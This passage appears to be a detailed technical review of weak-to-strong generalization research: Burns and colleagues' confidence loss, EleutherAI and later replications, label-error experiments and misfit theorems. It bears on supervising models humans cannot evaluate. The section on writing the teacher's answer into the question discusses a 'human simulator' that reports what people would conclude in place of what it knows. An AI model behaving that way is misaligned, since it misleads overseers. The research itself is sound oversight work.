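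In a handful of the most successful settings, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. On a two-class task, this happens exactly when the student corrects more than half of its teacher's errors. Both measures count the questions both models get right, but agreement also counts those both get wrong, while accuracy also counts those only the student gets right. In the table, the student with the confidence loss corrects 18 of its teacher's 30 errors, and its agreement of 76% is below its accuracy of 82%.

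Even without the confidence loss, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, although larger models have more capacity to copy them. This fits the suspicion that small models are unusually hard for large ones to imitate. When Burns and colleagues made the weak labels trivially easy to copy, most of the gains disappeared.

### EleutherAI's repeat with open models

GPT-4's base model isn't public, so outside researchers have had to test the loss on other models. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to teach Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. It used the same collection of language datasets plus a few more, for a total of 25. The teacher, the student and the ceiling model were all nearly perfect on four of them, which left 21 that could show a difference.

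EleutherAI computed PGR from ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so a general lean towards "yes" or "no" doesn't affect it. By this measure, the student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets.

The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. A fair coin lands heads at least 16 times in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time. EleutherAI also used tests that account for the size of each difference, and these gave weaker evidence. A t-test for a positive average effect gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size, gave p = 0.079. Since these results are weaker than the count of 16 would suggest, the few datasets where the loss did harm must mostly have been ones with larger differences. The loss therefore seems to give frequent but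 small improvements and to do more damage when it fails.

This is consistent with the 2023 result, because Burns and colleagues also saw little effect at roughly these model sizes. EleutherAI estimated where its models would fall on the original curves, assuming that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters and that computing power grows with the square of the parameter count. Under these assumptions, the student used about one sixty-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and about 250 times as much as its teacher.

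The other methods EleutherAI tried gave no consistent gain:

- **Relabelling.** The trained student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy of the model trained on the new labels. If the student is more accurate than its teacher on that data, the new labels are better than the old ones, and a copy that imitated them perfectly would do no worse than the first student. Two rounds of this brought no reliable improvement.
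- **Other losses.** One version replaced the hardened prediction with an entropy penalty. Another trained only on the examples where the student was not yet confident.
- **Probes.** EleutherAI trained simple classifiers on the student's internal activations before fine-tuning. It used their predictions directly, used them as replacement labels, and used them to discard the weak labels that a classifier most strongly contradicted. All three generally did worse than ordinary training on weak labels, though the probes occasionally beat the student on a single dataset.

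The discarding experiment bears most directly on confident disagreement. It removed the 10% of weak labels that a simple probe of the pretrained model most strongly disagreed with. This should have cleaned up the data if most of those disagreements had been right, but it did not help. However, a simple probe may poorly measure what the whole model has learned, so the result is stronger evidence against these probes than against the student's own predictions. EleutherAI's explanation is that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student has learned about these tasks.

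### Later tests

Lang, Huang and Li (2025) make one of the more direct comparisons in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used OpenAI's released code and default settings to train a 14-billion-parameter student, Qwen-14B, on labels from two teachers, GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about a hundredth of the student's parameters.

| Task | Teacher | PGR, plain training | PGR, confidence loss |
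|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (SciQ) | GPT-2 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | Qwen-1.8B | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | GPT-2 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | Qwen-1.8B | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Commonsense reading (CosmosQA) | GPT-2 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Commonsense reading (CosmosQA) | Qwen-1.8B | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The largest improvement is about 0.15, and the average over the six rows is 0.06. The BoolQ result with GPT-2 is the most worrying. The teacher scored 64.9% and the student with the confidence loss scored 62.2%, so the student must have been wrong in more than half of the cases where they disagreed. The same student model reached 89.9% when trained on ground truth, so a capable student and a wide gap between the two models were evidently not enough for the student to beat its teacher. The teacher's labels may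 have been too inaccurate for the student to learn the task well before the loss began to reinforce its answers, but one row can't establish that.

In the same experiments, the adaptive loss of Guo and colleagues did worse than the fixed-weight loss in four of these six cases, although it had done slightly better on images. The product version of the loss, which Burns and colleagues had found clearly inferior in early tests, came close to the main loss in most cases and beat it by 0.15 on CosmosQA with the Qwen teacher. The ranking of these methods apparently depends on the task and the models.

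Other tests also gave mixed results. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement for GPT-2-series models on data about harmless responses. It used a weight of only 0.2 for the student's own predictions because the small batches made the confidence term unstable.

Le, Cao and colleagues (*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, 2026) tested reward modelling again with newer open models. Llama-3.2-1B taught Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B taught Qwen3-8B, each on six preference datasets. The confidence loss beat plain training in 6 of the 12 comparisons, the number expected by chance. On average, students trained with the confidence loss were 1.56 percentage points below the ceiling, compared with 1.01 for plain training.

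These reward models had little room to improve, though. For the Qwen pair on one safety dataset, the ceiling was less than a tenth of a point above the teacher, so an ordinary gain of about 1.2 points produced a PGR of 15.4. The widest gap between teacher and ceiling was about five points, for the Llama pair on the HelpSteer3 dataset. In that case, the student scored 1.7 points above its teacher with plain training and 2.1 points below it with the confidence loss.

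On another set of helpfulness comparisons, which it had not trained on, that second student beat the teacher by 8.1 points, while the plainly trained student beat it by 1.5. Perhaps the loss kept the second student closer to a general standard of helpfulness and further from the habits of HelpSteer3's raters. If so, some of its "wrong" disagreements on HelpSteer3 were wrong only by that dataset's standards. But this case was unusual, and averaged over all the datasets, the loss made almost no difference to how well students did on unfamiliar preferences.

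Training a student on weak labels is harder when the teacher labels unfamiliar data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, the teacher learned from clear photographs and then labelled corrupted ones. Plainly trained students did worse than their teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. The paper's method, which learns how much weight to give each of several teachers, improved on the best alternative by 55% for images and 57% for text. The alternatives included the confidence loss.

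None of these tests shows a gain close to the rise from 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but none truly repeats that experiment either. In the tests that compare the loss directly with plain training, the students have at most 14 billion parameters, and the gaps are much narrower than the widest one at OpenAI. The large gain therefore remains a single result on private models. The small and irregular gains since then are consistent with the original finding that the loss matters most for very large students, but they are not independent evidence for it.

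### Choosing a method without ground truth

All of these comparisons use true labels to decide which method is best. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that true labels would be missing in the situation they ultimately care about, where models solve tasks that people cannot evaluate.

Burns and colleagues also needed the true labels to find the best method, which was different for each of the three kinds of task. They got no clear improvement from stronger regularization, losses designed for noisy labels, averaging the model's weights over training, or asking the student to answer rephrased questions consistently. Training only on the teacher's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. Someone with only weak labels would have had no obvious reason to pick the confidence loss over these alternatives, or to leave it out for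 a task like BoolQ.

Using weak labels to choose between students can select the less accurate one. In the invented table, the plain student agrees with the teacher on 86% of new questions and the other student on 76%. A user who keeps the student that better matches the teacher would therefore choose the plain student, which has 74% accuracy, over the other, which has 82%. Any check against weak labels has this bias, because it counts a student's correction of the teacher's mistake as an error. The same bias would push α, the weight on the student's own answers, towards zero.

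Burns and colleagues partly addressed this problem by keeping GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development and tuning the settings only on smaller models and eight datasets. The result for the largest student is therefore not just a product of trying settings until one worked for GPT-4. It is evidence that someone can tune a method on tasks with known answers and then use it on a larger model and on tasks they have not checked.

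But the held-out tasks were very similar to the others. All were public benchmarks with two balanced classes and questions that people could answer. The results for chess and reward modelling suggest that a choice made on one kind of task may not suit another. The description of the loss also doesn't explain why the largest students had a higher maximum α.

EleutherAI concluded from its uneven results that a human supervising a superhuman model would still need a validation set. Even if the student learns the right thing, someone has to verify this using a signal more reliable than the human labels the student trained on.

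Such a check could be small if experts can settle individual cases, even at high cost. Questions where student and teacher agree don't affect which is more accurate, so the experts can label only a random sample of the disagreements. If q is the share of disagreements where the student is right, the standard error of its estimate from n labels is roughly the square root of q(1 − q)/n. With 100 labels and a true q of 0.6, that is about 0.05, just enough to tell 0.6 from 0.5. If q is 0.75, around 20 labels would do. The sample has to come from the same kind of questions the student will face, and the calculation doesn't help where even the experts can't tell who is right.

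Correct labels from a related task are another possible source. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that their network for spotting correct weak labels worked well when transferred from one multiple-choice benchmark to another. It was less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

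## Experiments that vary the teacher's errors and the student's prior knowledge

In the benchmark experiments, the teacher's mistakes were whatever mistakes a small model made. Researchers can test whether the kind of mistake matters by keeping the teacher's accuracy fixed and changing only which examples it labels wrongly. If two teachers each label 70 out of 100 questions correctly and their students get different scores, the difference must come from the pattern of errors. Other experiments change what the student has learned before it trains on any weak labels.

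### Errors the student can copy, and errors it can't

Burns and colleagues began with linear probes because these let them control what the student could imitate. They recorded the internal activations of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 series on a set of science questions, which turned each question into a long list of numbers. The teacher was a probe that used only the first part of the list. The student was a probe that used more of it, so it could reproduce the teacher exactly by ignoring the extra numbers. They trained each teacher on 10,000 correctly labelled examples, then used it to label another 13,000 for the student.

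The students hardly improved on their teachers. They agreed with their teachers far more often than the teachers were right, which means they had learned the mistakes too. Agreement still fell short of 100%, probably because the students had limited data and light regularization.

The researchers then replaced the teacher's labels with correct labels and flipped enough of them at random to match the teacher's accuracy. This time the students scored well above the accuracy of their labels.

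The difference comes from the cross-entropy loss. If 30% of labels flip at random in a group of similar questions whose right answer is "yes", the loss is lowest when the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, which still counts as "yes". If the teacher answers "no" to the whole group, the loss is lowest when that probability is 0.

A third experiment combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a probe that used 300 of the numbers. The student was about as accurate as the probe had been before the flips, so training removed the effect of the flips but not the probe's own mistakes.

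Random slips in the labels make PGR harder to interpret. If a labeller's judgments are right 80% of the time but slips randomly flip 20% of the labels, then 68% of the labels are right (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A student that averages out the slips reaches 80%. With a strong ceiling of 90%, its PGR is 12/22, or about 0.55, even though it hasn't corrected any of the labeller's misconceptions. Human labels contain both careless slips and shared misconceptions, and only the slips average out with more data.

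### Six sets of labels with the same accuracy

Burns and colleagues next fine-tuned whole language models on six sets of labels. One set came from an ordinary weak teacher. They made the other five by flipping ground-truth labels until the error rate matched that teacher's.

| Which labels are wrong | What a student must learn to copy the errors |
|---|---|
| Those the weak teacher gets wrong | The habits of a smaller model |
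| A random selection | Nothing learnable |
| Those with the longest prompts | A rule about length |
| Those with the shortest prompts | A rule about length |
| Those the strong ceiling model is least sure of | Which questions are hard for a strong model |
| Those the strong ceiling model gets right most confidently | To reverse its clearest answers |

Students' results varied widely across the six sets of labels, even though the sets were equally accurate. A teacher's accuracy is therefore not enough to predict how well its student will do.

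The type of error also affected how training progressed. With a real weak teacher, the student often improved at first and then learned the teacher's mistakes, as in the benchmark experiments. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, the student learned them much faster, presumably because length is easy to detect. With random flips, the student often kept improving throughout training.

The last two rows of the table matter most for confident disagreement. When the wrong labels fall on questions the student would answer confidently and correctly, keeping to its own answers should correct them. On questions it finds hard, its answers may be little better than guesses, so keeping to them would gain little. But the questions it finds easy are also the ones that best show it which task is intended, so wrong labels on them could mislead it before the confidence term reaches full weight.

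Burns and colleagues warn that it is trivial to choose errors that still let students generalize well, such as random noise. Randomly flipped labels are therefore an easy test of a method, and they are a poor model of human errors.

### Writing the teacher's answer into the question

Christiano and colleagues describe a human simulator, a model that reports what a person would conclude instead of what it knows. Burns and colleagues created an extreme version of this by making the teacher trivially easy to imitate. They ended every prompt by stating that the answer was "correct" or "incorrect", according to the weak label, and asking what the student thought. The student could then match its teacher by copying that word from the prompt.

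| | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

Nearly all of the improvement disappeared. The confidence loss still produced a real gain on several tasks, but the average gain is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The formula for the loss may explain why it helped so little. If the student learns to copy the label in the prompt during the warm-up, its own prediction is the teacher's answer by the time α is high. For example, if the weak label is 0.3 and the student has learned to answer "no", its hardened prediction is 0. At α = 0.75, the training target is then 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075, while the target in plain training would be 0.3. The confidence loss would therefore make this student more certain of the copied answer.

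This is a serious objection to relying on confidence when the teacher is a person. If future models predict human judgement well, they may anticipate a wrong human label almost as easily as if it were written in the prompt. Such a student would disagree with the labels too rarely to correct them.

Some evidence points the other way. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors on the language tasks and agreed with their teachers less often on chess and reward modelling. Burns and colleagues cite earlier work on distillation, in which one network trains on another's predictions. That work found that networks have surprising difficulty matching each other, even with enough capacity.

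This trend may not hold for human teachers. A larger model would probably be better both at the task and at predicting human mistakes, and nobody knows which would affect training more. Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results with human teachers who perform at about a third-grade level, whose mistakes a large model might predict more easily than a small model's.

### What the student already knows

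Burns and colleagues call a concept salient when it is easy to bring out what the student already knows about it. They tested how easy this is on seven language tasks by prompting models with a written instruction, alone or with five solved examples, without fine-tuning them. Most model sizes did poorly, but for the largest models, five correctly labelled examples in the prompt worked about as well as full fine-tuning on many of the tasks.

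For the largest students, using weak labels for the five examples matched or beat plain fine-tuning on the whole set of weak labels, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better. Five examples can't teach a model science or ethics, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the model.

A cleaner way to vary prior knowledge is to take one model at many points during its pretraining, because its architecture and size stay the same while the amount it has learned changes. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two openly available language models, as students. The teachers were one-billion-parameter models such as Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, and the task was to predict which of two responses people would judge more helpful or more harmless.

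Students taken from early in pretraining, including roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints, failed to beat their teachers. Later students overtook the teacher, and their accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated. A large network therefore also needs knowledge from pretraining to beat its teacher.

Yao and colleagues also found that they could predict a student's success from a linear probe of the pretrained model. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the accuracy of students trained on weak labels (R² ≈ 0.90). It was a better predictor than the model's pretraining loss. The students were themselves linear classifiers on top of a frozen model, so a model whose activations separate the two classes well would be expected to do well in both tests. The probe also needs correct labels, so someone without them can't use it to check whether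 a student is ready.

If salience matters, making a concept more salient should help even when the labels stay the same. Burns and colleagues therefore tried extra language-model training on conversations, which raised PGR on reward modelling by 10 to 20 percentage points. Earlier research had found that a model trained only to predict the text of online reviews comes to represent whether a review is positive or negative, and they hoped that training on conversations would similarly lead a model to represent the quality of a response. PGR also rose when both the student and its teacher had the extra training, so the improvement did not depend on giving the student an advantage.

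The researchers removed the human preferences, but people or stronger models had written some of the responses in the conversations. The student could therefore have learned what good responses look like from writers more capable than its teacher. Burns and colleagues suggested collecting responses only from weaker models to rule this out, but left that experiment for later.

Weak labels themselves can also make a concept easier to find. Burns and colleagues compared three ways of using correct labels on a subset of their language tasks:

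| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Train a linear probe on the pretrained model | 72% |
| Fine-tune on weak labels first, then train a linear probe | 78% |
| Fine-tune the whole model on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on the weak labels closed six of the ten points between the simple probe and full training. The probe on the fine-tuned model also did noticeably better than that model's own answers. So the student's activations separated right from wrong answers better than its output did, which suggests that part of the problem is in the last step, where the student turns its activations into an answer. This isn't a usable method yet, because the probe was trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues propose looking for a way to train such a probe with only weak labels.

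### Knowledge that was never in the training text

In all the language experiments, the students had probably already read good answers to similar questions, a weakness that Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. A superhuman model's most important knowledge could instead come from its own practice or from patterns no person has described, in which case no text would show the model what a correct answer looks like.

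Burns and colleagues used images to test whether weak labels can bring out knowledge that the student never encountered as an answer in training. Their teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were built on DINO models, which learn from images without labels. A DINO model can detect that two photographs are alike, but it was never trained on category names and cannot be prompted for one. The researchers froze the DINO models, trained a linear classifier on each using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 ImageNet photographs, and tested the classifiers on another 10,000.

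| Student | Teacher | Student trained on weak labels | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students beat their teacher by a clear margin, so a student trained on weak labels can surpass its teacher at least some of the time. This only partly answers the objection, because people can see and name these categories, and a good image model already places similar photographs close together. Those conditions may not hold for a judgement that no human can make, such as whether a very complicated program is safe. The stronger student also recovered a smaller share of its gap.

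*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (the study with corrupted photographs) repeated the experiment with the larger DINO model and added the confidence loss. A slightly weaker AlexNet teacher scored 54.9%. The student reached 66.8% with plain training and 68.3% with the confidence loss, against a ceiling of 74.5%. So the loss can help a little even when the student was pretrained without labels.

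### When the teacher labels unfamiliar data

The same study shows how much these results depend on the teacher working with familiar data. The researchers trained AlexNet teachers on images from one source and had them label images from another: wildlife photographs from new camera locations, tissue slides from a different hospital, and satellite images from a different period.

| Images | Teacher | Plain training | Confidence loss | Strong ceiling |
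|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, same source | 54.9% | 66.8% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| Animals, new locations | 43.8% | 46.8% | 48.0% | 94.8% |
| Tissue, new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 68.9% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, new period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 24.8% | 59.7% |

The ceilings show that the students had plenty of relevant knowledge. On the animal photographs, a classifier on the same DINO model could reach 94.8% with correct labels. Yet both forms of weak training recovered less than a tenth of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling on all three shifted datasets. On the satellite images, both students scored below the teacher, and the one trained with the confidence loss scored lower.

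On text, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training in four of five comparisons with a shift. One of these used a 70-billion-parameter student, larger than the students in the open-model benchmark comparisons. Its half-billion-parameter teacher had learned from Indian medical exams and then labelled questions from American ones. The student scored 27.6% with plain training and 27.5% with the confidence loss, with a ceiling of 36.4%. The teacher was right only 25.7% of the time, though, so the labels may have carried too little information for any method to use.

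Throughout the study, an unfamiliar source changes how many examples the teacher gets wrong as well as which ones. On ordinary photographs, the AlexNet teacher was right 56.3% of the time and a smaller DINO student had a PGR of 0.74. When the researchers exaggerated the colours, the teacher's accuracy fell to 45.7% and PGR fell to 0.44. With an effect like frosted glass, accuracy was only 10.7% and PGR was −0.09. Some of the decline in PGR must come from having fewer correct labels, whatever the pattern of the errors.

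The study's method, RAVEN, uses the student's predictions to choose between several teachers that differ only in their random initialization. The student first trains on the examples where all the teachers agree. After that, its training target is a weighted average of the teachers' predictions. Training adjusts these weights along with the student, giving more weight to teachers whose predictions fit the student's. Without the first stage, the weights would shift toward whichever teacher happened to resemble the untrained student, much as a high α at the start of training would reinforce arbitrary answers.

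RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, although it had no correct labels. Average accuracy over the three shifted image datasets was 46.8% with one teacher, about 49.8% with a simple average of three and 52.0% with RAVEN, so more than half of the gain came from having several teachers. Judging a whole teacher is also easier than settling a single disagreement, because the student can be wrong on many examples and still favour the better teacher overall.

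### Shortcuts in the teacher's data

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) changed one feature of the data, a spurious correlation. This is a pattern that helps to predict the label in a dataset but has nothing to do with what the label means. In the paper's Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A classifier can do well on such data by looking at the background, but it then fails on the minority of birds that appear in front of the other background.

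The experiments separately varied the share of images from minority groups in the teacher's training data and in the data it labelled for the student. They used four image datasets and up to ten pairs of pretrained models, with test data in which the groups were equally common. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, students gained more as their own data became more balanced, and on Waterbirds this was true of all ten pairs.

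When the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, the opposite happened. Students improved on their teachers if their own data was just as unbalanced, but improved less as it became more balanced. This seems odd, because balanced data normally helps a model avoid shortcuts.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a teacher relies on the background and is right on 95% of majority images but only 50% of minority ones. If 5% of the student's images are in the minority, about 7% of its labels are wrong. If half the images are in the minority, about 28% of the labels are wrong, and most of those errors follow the background. Balancing the images without correcting the labels gives the student many more examples of the teacher's shortcut.

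Liu and colleagues then used the student's confidence to repair the damage. After ordinary training on weak labels, they kept only the examples on which the student was most confident and trained it again on those. The labels were still the teacher's. To limit the effect of wrong ones, they replaced cross-entropy with

(1 − p^r) / r,

where p is the probability the student gives to the weak label and r is a setting between 0 and 1. In the two-class case, this multiplies the usual push towards the weak label by p^r. With r = 0.5, a student that gives the weak label a probability of 0.05 feels a push of about 0.21 instead of 0.95. For a student that gives it 0.95, the push hardly changes. A weak label that contradicts a confident student therefore has much less influence, but the student's own answer never becomes a training target, as it does in the confidence loss.

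Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, each with one pair of models on one dataset. Half of the 70 comparisons used unbalanced data for the teacher and balanced data for the student, and the other half used the reverse. The average relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on a dataset of faces to 11.7% on a set of objects with altered backgrounds. The three comparisons without an improvement all used unbalanced teacher data and balanced student data.

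In that harder setting, choosing the examples mattered much more than changing the loss. Retraining on all the examples instead of only the confident ones lowered performance by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by at most 1.0. Burns and colleagues had also tried the alternative loss on weak labels and found no improvement over cross-entropy. The selection tended to remove minority images, which a teacher that relies on backgrounds is most likely to mislabel. The student's confidence helped here to find labels to leave out, which is a more modest use than overruling them. It would be less useful if the student were equally confident about images where the shortcut fails.

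## What theorems say about disagreement and accuracy

On a two-class task, the student's accuracy gain over its teacher is D(2q − 1), where D is the share of examples on which they disagree and the win share q is the fraction of those disagreements in which the student is right. We can't measure q without ground truth, but a theorem could prove, from how the student was trained, that it must be right in most disagreements. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved something close to this for regression, where a model predicts a number instead of choosing a class.

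### The misfit inequality

Take the distance between two models to be the average squared difference between their predictions. A model's error is its distance from the ground truth, and the misfit is the distance between the trained student and the weak labels. The theorem is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

A user can compute the misfit without any correct labels, so under the theorem's assumptions the user also knows the minimum improvement. There are three assumptions:

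- The target lies in the student's class. Some function that fine-tuning could reach is exactly right.
- The class is convex, which means that if the student can learn two functions, it can also learn any weighted average of them. This is true when fine-tuning trains only a final linear layer on top of a frozen pretrained model.
- The student finds the function in its class that best fits the weak labels, over the whole data distribution and not just a sample.

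The teacher can be any function. The proof treats the target T, the teacher W and the student S as points in space, and ⟨a, b⟩ is the average product of two differences, a and b.

1. The class is convex and contains both S and T, so it contains every point S + t(T − S) on the line between them.
2. S is the closest point in the class to W, so a small step towards T cannot bring the student closer to W. Expanding the squares gives 2t⟨T − S, S − W⟩ + t²|T − S|² ≥ 0.
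3. Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves ⟨T − S, S − W⟩ ≥ 0. The angle at S between the target and the teacher is therefore at least a right angle.
4. The teacher's error |T − W|² equals |T − S|² + |S − W|² + 2⟨T − S, S − W⟩. The last term is not negative, so the teacher's error is at least the student's error plus the misfit.

A small example shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose there are two questions with numerical answers, and each model is a point whose coordinates are its two predictions. The student can predict any number for the first question but always predicts 0 for the second, so its class is the horizontal axis. The teacher is at (2, 3), and the closest the student can get to it is (2, 0). In the table, differences are squared and added across the two questions.

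| | Target at (1, 0) | Target at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 10 | 1 |
| Student's error | 1 | 10 |
| Misfit | 9 | 9 |

With the target at (1, 0), the teacher is off by 1 horizontally and by 3 vertically. The student cannot copy the vertical error (an unimitable error), so training removes it. The student copies the horizontal error (an imitable one) in full, and more weak labels would not help. A teacher at (2, 0) would have only the imitable error, so both the misfit and the gain would be zero.

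When the target is at (1, 3), outside the student's class, the same disagreement raises the error from 1 to 10. The teacher, the student and the misfit are identical in the two columns, so the user can't tell which case applies. The guarantee depends on the student's class containing the target, and the user can't test that with weak labels.

Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for a student that can only approximate the target and trains on a finite sample. This version adds error terms to the right-hand side. One is proportional to the square root of the smallest error the student's class allows, so an unavoidable error of 0.01 adds some multiple of 0.1, which can easily be larger than the misfit.

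### Disagreement that an extra loss creates

The theorem covers the disagreement that remains after the student has fitted the weak labels as well as it can. It doesn't justify adding a loss to increase that disagreement. For example, with the target at (1, 0) again, an extra loss could push the student along the axis, away from its best fit at (2, 0).

| Student's position | Misfit | Student's error |
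|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the best fit | 9 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 13 | 1 |
| (4, 0) | 13 | 9 |

The last two students disagree with the teacher equally, but one has nine times the other's error. If the inequality held for them, both errors would be at most 10 − 13 = −3, which is impossible for a squared error. When a student is not at its best fit, the amount of disagreement no longer determines how much it has gained in accuracy.

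The result also does not carry over to hard yes-or-no answers. If predictions can only be 0 or 1, the misfit is simply the disagreement rate D. The inequality would then require D(2q − 1) ≥ D, so q = 1 and the student is right in every disagreement. The proof fails because hard answers are not a convex class, since the average of a "yes" and a "no" is neither. Charikar and colleagues state that their work does not address classification. They note that any misfit in their setting is in the correct direction, whereas the kind of disagreement may matter in classification. They expect a similar relationship in classification, partly because the confidence loss lowered agreement and raised accuracy for Burns and colleagues, but they have no proof.

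### Testing the inequality

In simulations with 100 new tasks, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. It was no larger because, when the student's class consists of all linear functions, the student can move away from the target as well as towards it, so the term in step 3 must be zero and the inequality becomes an equality. The pattern also held when they made the class non-convex by adding a curved function, such as a sigmoid, after the linear layer.

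They then reversed the roles and had the model with the better representation teach the one with the worse representation. The misfit now matched the student's loss of accuracy. The same thing happened without a deliberate swap when they cut the pretraining data from ten tasks with 2,000 examples each to five tasks with 250 each. With so little data, the eight-layer student had learned a worse representation than its two-layer teacher. A larger network is therefore not automatically the "strong" one, and a user who assumed it was would mistake the student's loss of accuracy for a gain.

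Charikar and colleagues ran tests on real data in which models predicted properties of molecules, such as solubility. They trained the same student model separately on labels from each of eight small teachers, then used the theorem to choose the student for which the teacher's error minus misfit was lowest. On two of three datasets, this student also had the lowest true error. However, the rule requires the teacher's true error, which can't be measured without correct labels for at least a test set.

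The inequality did not hold exactly. On Lipop, one of the datasets where the rule worked, all eight students' errors exceeded the teacher's error minus the misfit, by 0.04 to 0.17. On another dataset some of the predicted maximum errors were negative. Charikar and colleagues attribute this to the extra error terms, which were evidently not small.

### Reverse KL and the confident student

Language models usually train on cross-entropy, not squared error. Minimizing cross-entropy on weak labels is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from teacher to student, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a weak label w and a student's probability f, this "forward" KL divergence is

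w log(w/f) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − f)).

The reverse KL divergence swaps the student's probability f and the teacher's probability w, so the terms are weighted by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. The derivative with respect to the student's logit z changes from f − w to f(1 − f)(z − z_w), where z_w is the teacher's logit. When the student is confident, f(1 − f) is close to zero, so a contradicting label changes z much less.

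| Weak label for "yes" | Student's "yes" | Push towards the label, forward KL | Push towards the label, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.09 |

Reverse KL therefore lets a confident student stay confident for longer, without adding the student's own answer to the target. Both losses are still lowest when f = w, so a student that could fit every example separately would eventually copy its teacher under either loss.

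*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* gives a different reason for using reverse KL. If a teacher labels a picture of a cat, its small probabilities for "tiger" and "dog" may be mostly noise, and forward KL forces the student to match them. Reverse KL lets the student concentrate on the answers the teacher is confident about. This argument is most convincing for tasks with many classes, but the paper's experiments all use only two classes.

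For reverse KL, the paper proves the same inequality with KL divergence in place of squared distance, so the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the misfit. The target must again lie in the student's class, which must be convex, and the student must find the best fit. The proof does not extend to forward KL. It relies on the fact that, at the best fit, a tiny step towards the target does not reduce the misfit. This determines the sign of the corresponding term for the whole step under squared error and reverse KL, but not under forward KL.

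Convexity is a much stronger assumption here than it was in regression. A classifier usually passes its linear layer's output through a sigmoid or softmax to get probabilities, and the resulting functions do not form a convex class. For example, averaging a model that always outputs 0.5 with one whose output rises from 0 to 1 along some feature gives a function that rises from 0.25 to 0.75, which no linear layer followed by a sigmoid can produce. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025), Mulgund and Pabbaraju prove the inequality for Bregman divergences, a broad family of distances that includes squared error and KL. They relax the convexity assumption by letting the student be a weighted average of k functions from its class, which adds an error term that shrinks as k grows.

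A related theorem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) applies to any two models, again with an added error term. It averages the misfit over independently drawn teachers and students. As the paper notes, this misfit is above zero even if the student is an independent copy of the teacher. Such a copy is no more accurate on average, so the error term must cancel the entire misfit. Two runs of the same training procedure can therefore disagree by chance without either being more accurate on average.

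The guarantee for reverse cross-entropy is weaker still. This loss is reverse KL plus the student's entropy, and it is lowest when the student gives all its probability to the teacher's preferred answer. It therefore makes the student confident in the teacher's answer, which may not be its own. For k classes, the paper proves that

student's error ≤ ½(teacher's error − misfit) + log k,

with errors measured in cross-entropy. It describes log k as negligible for two classes. But log k is exactly the loss of a model that gives every class the same probability, about 0.69 for two classes. If the teacher's error is 0.6 and the misfit is 0.1, the bound permits a student error of 0.94, which is worse than answering 0.5 to everything.

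The experiments are more encouraging than this bound. The paper compared losses on preference data about harmless and helpful responses, using 4,000 weakly labelled examples per dataset. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL outperformed forward KL in all 12 comparisons, and reverse cross-entropy matched or outperformed standard cross-entropy in 10 of 12. With Pythia models, the reverse losses did better in only 7 of 12. The paper suggests this is because Pythia teachers are better, so their labels contain less noise for the reverse losses to filter out.

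On the harmlessness data, the confidence loss at α = 0.2 gave a slight gain, which consistently grew when reverse cross-entropy replaced standard cross-entropy in the combined loss. This is little evidence about the much higher weights that Burns and colleagues used. According to the paper, reverse KL may amplify a teacher's biases or extreme noise.

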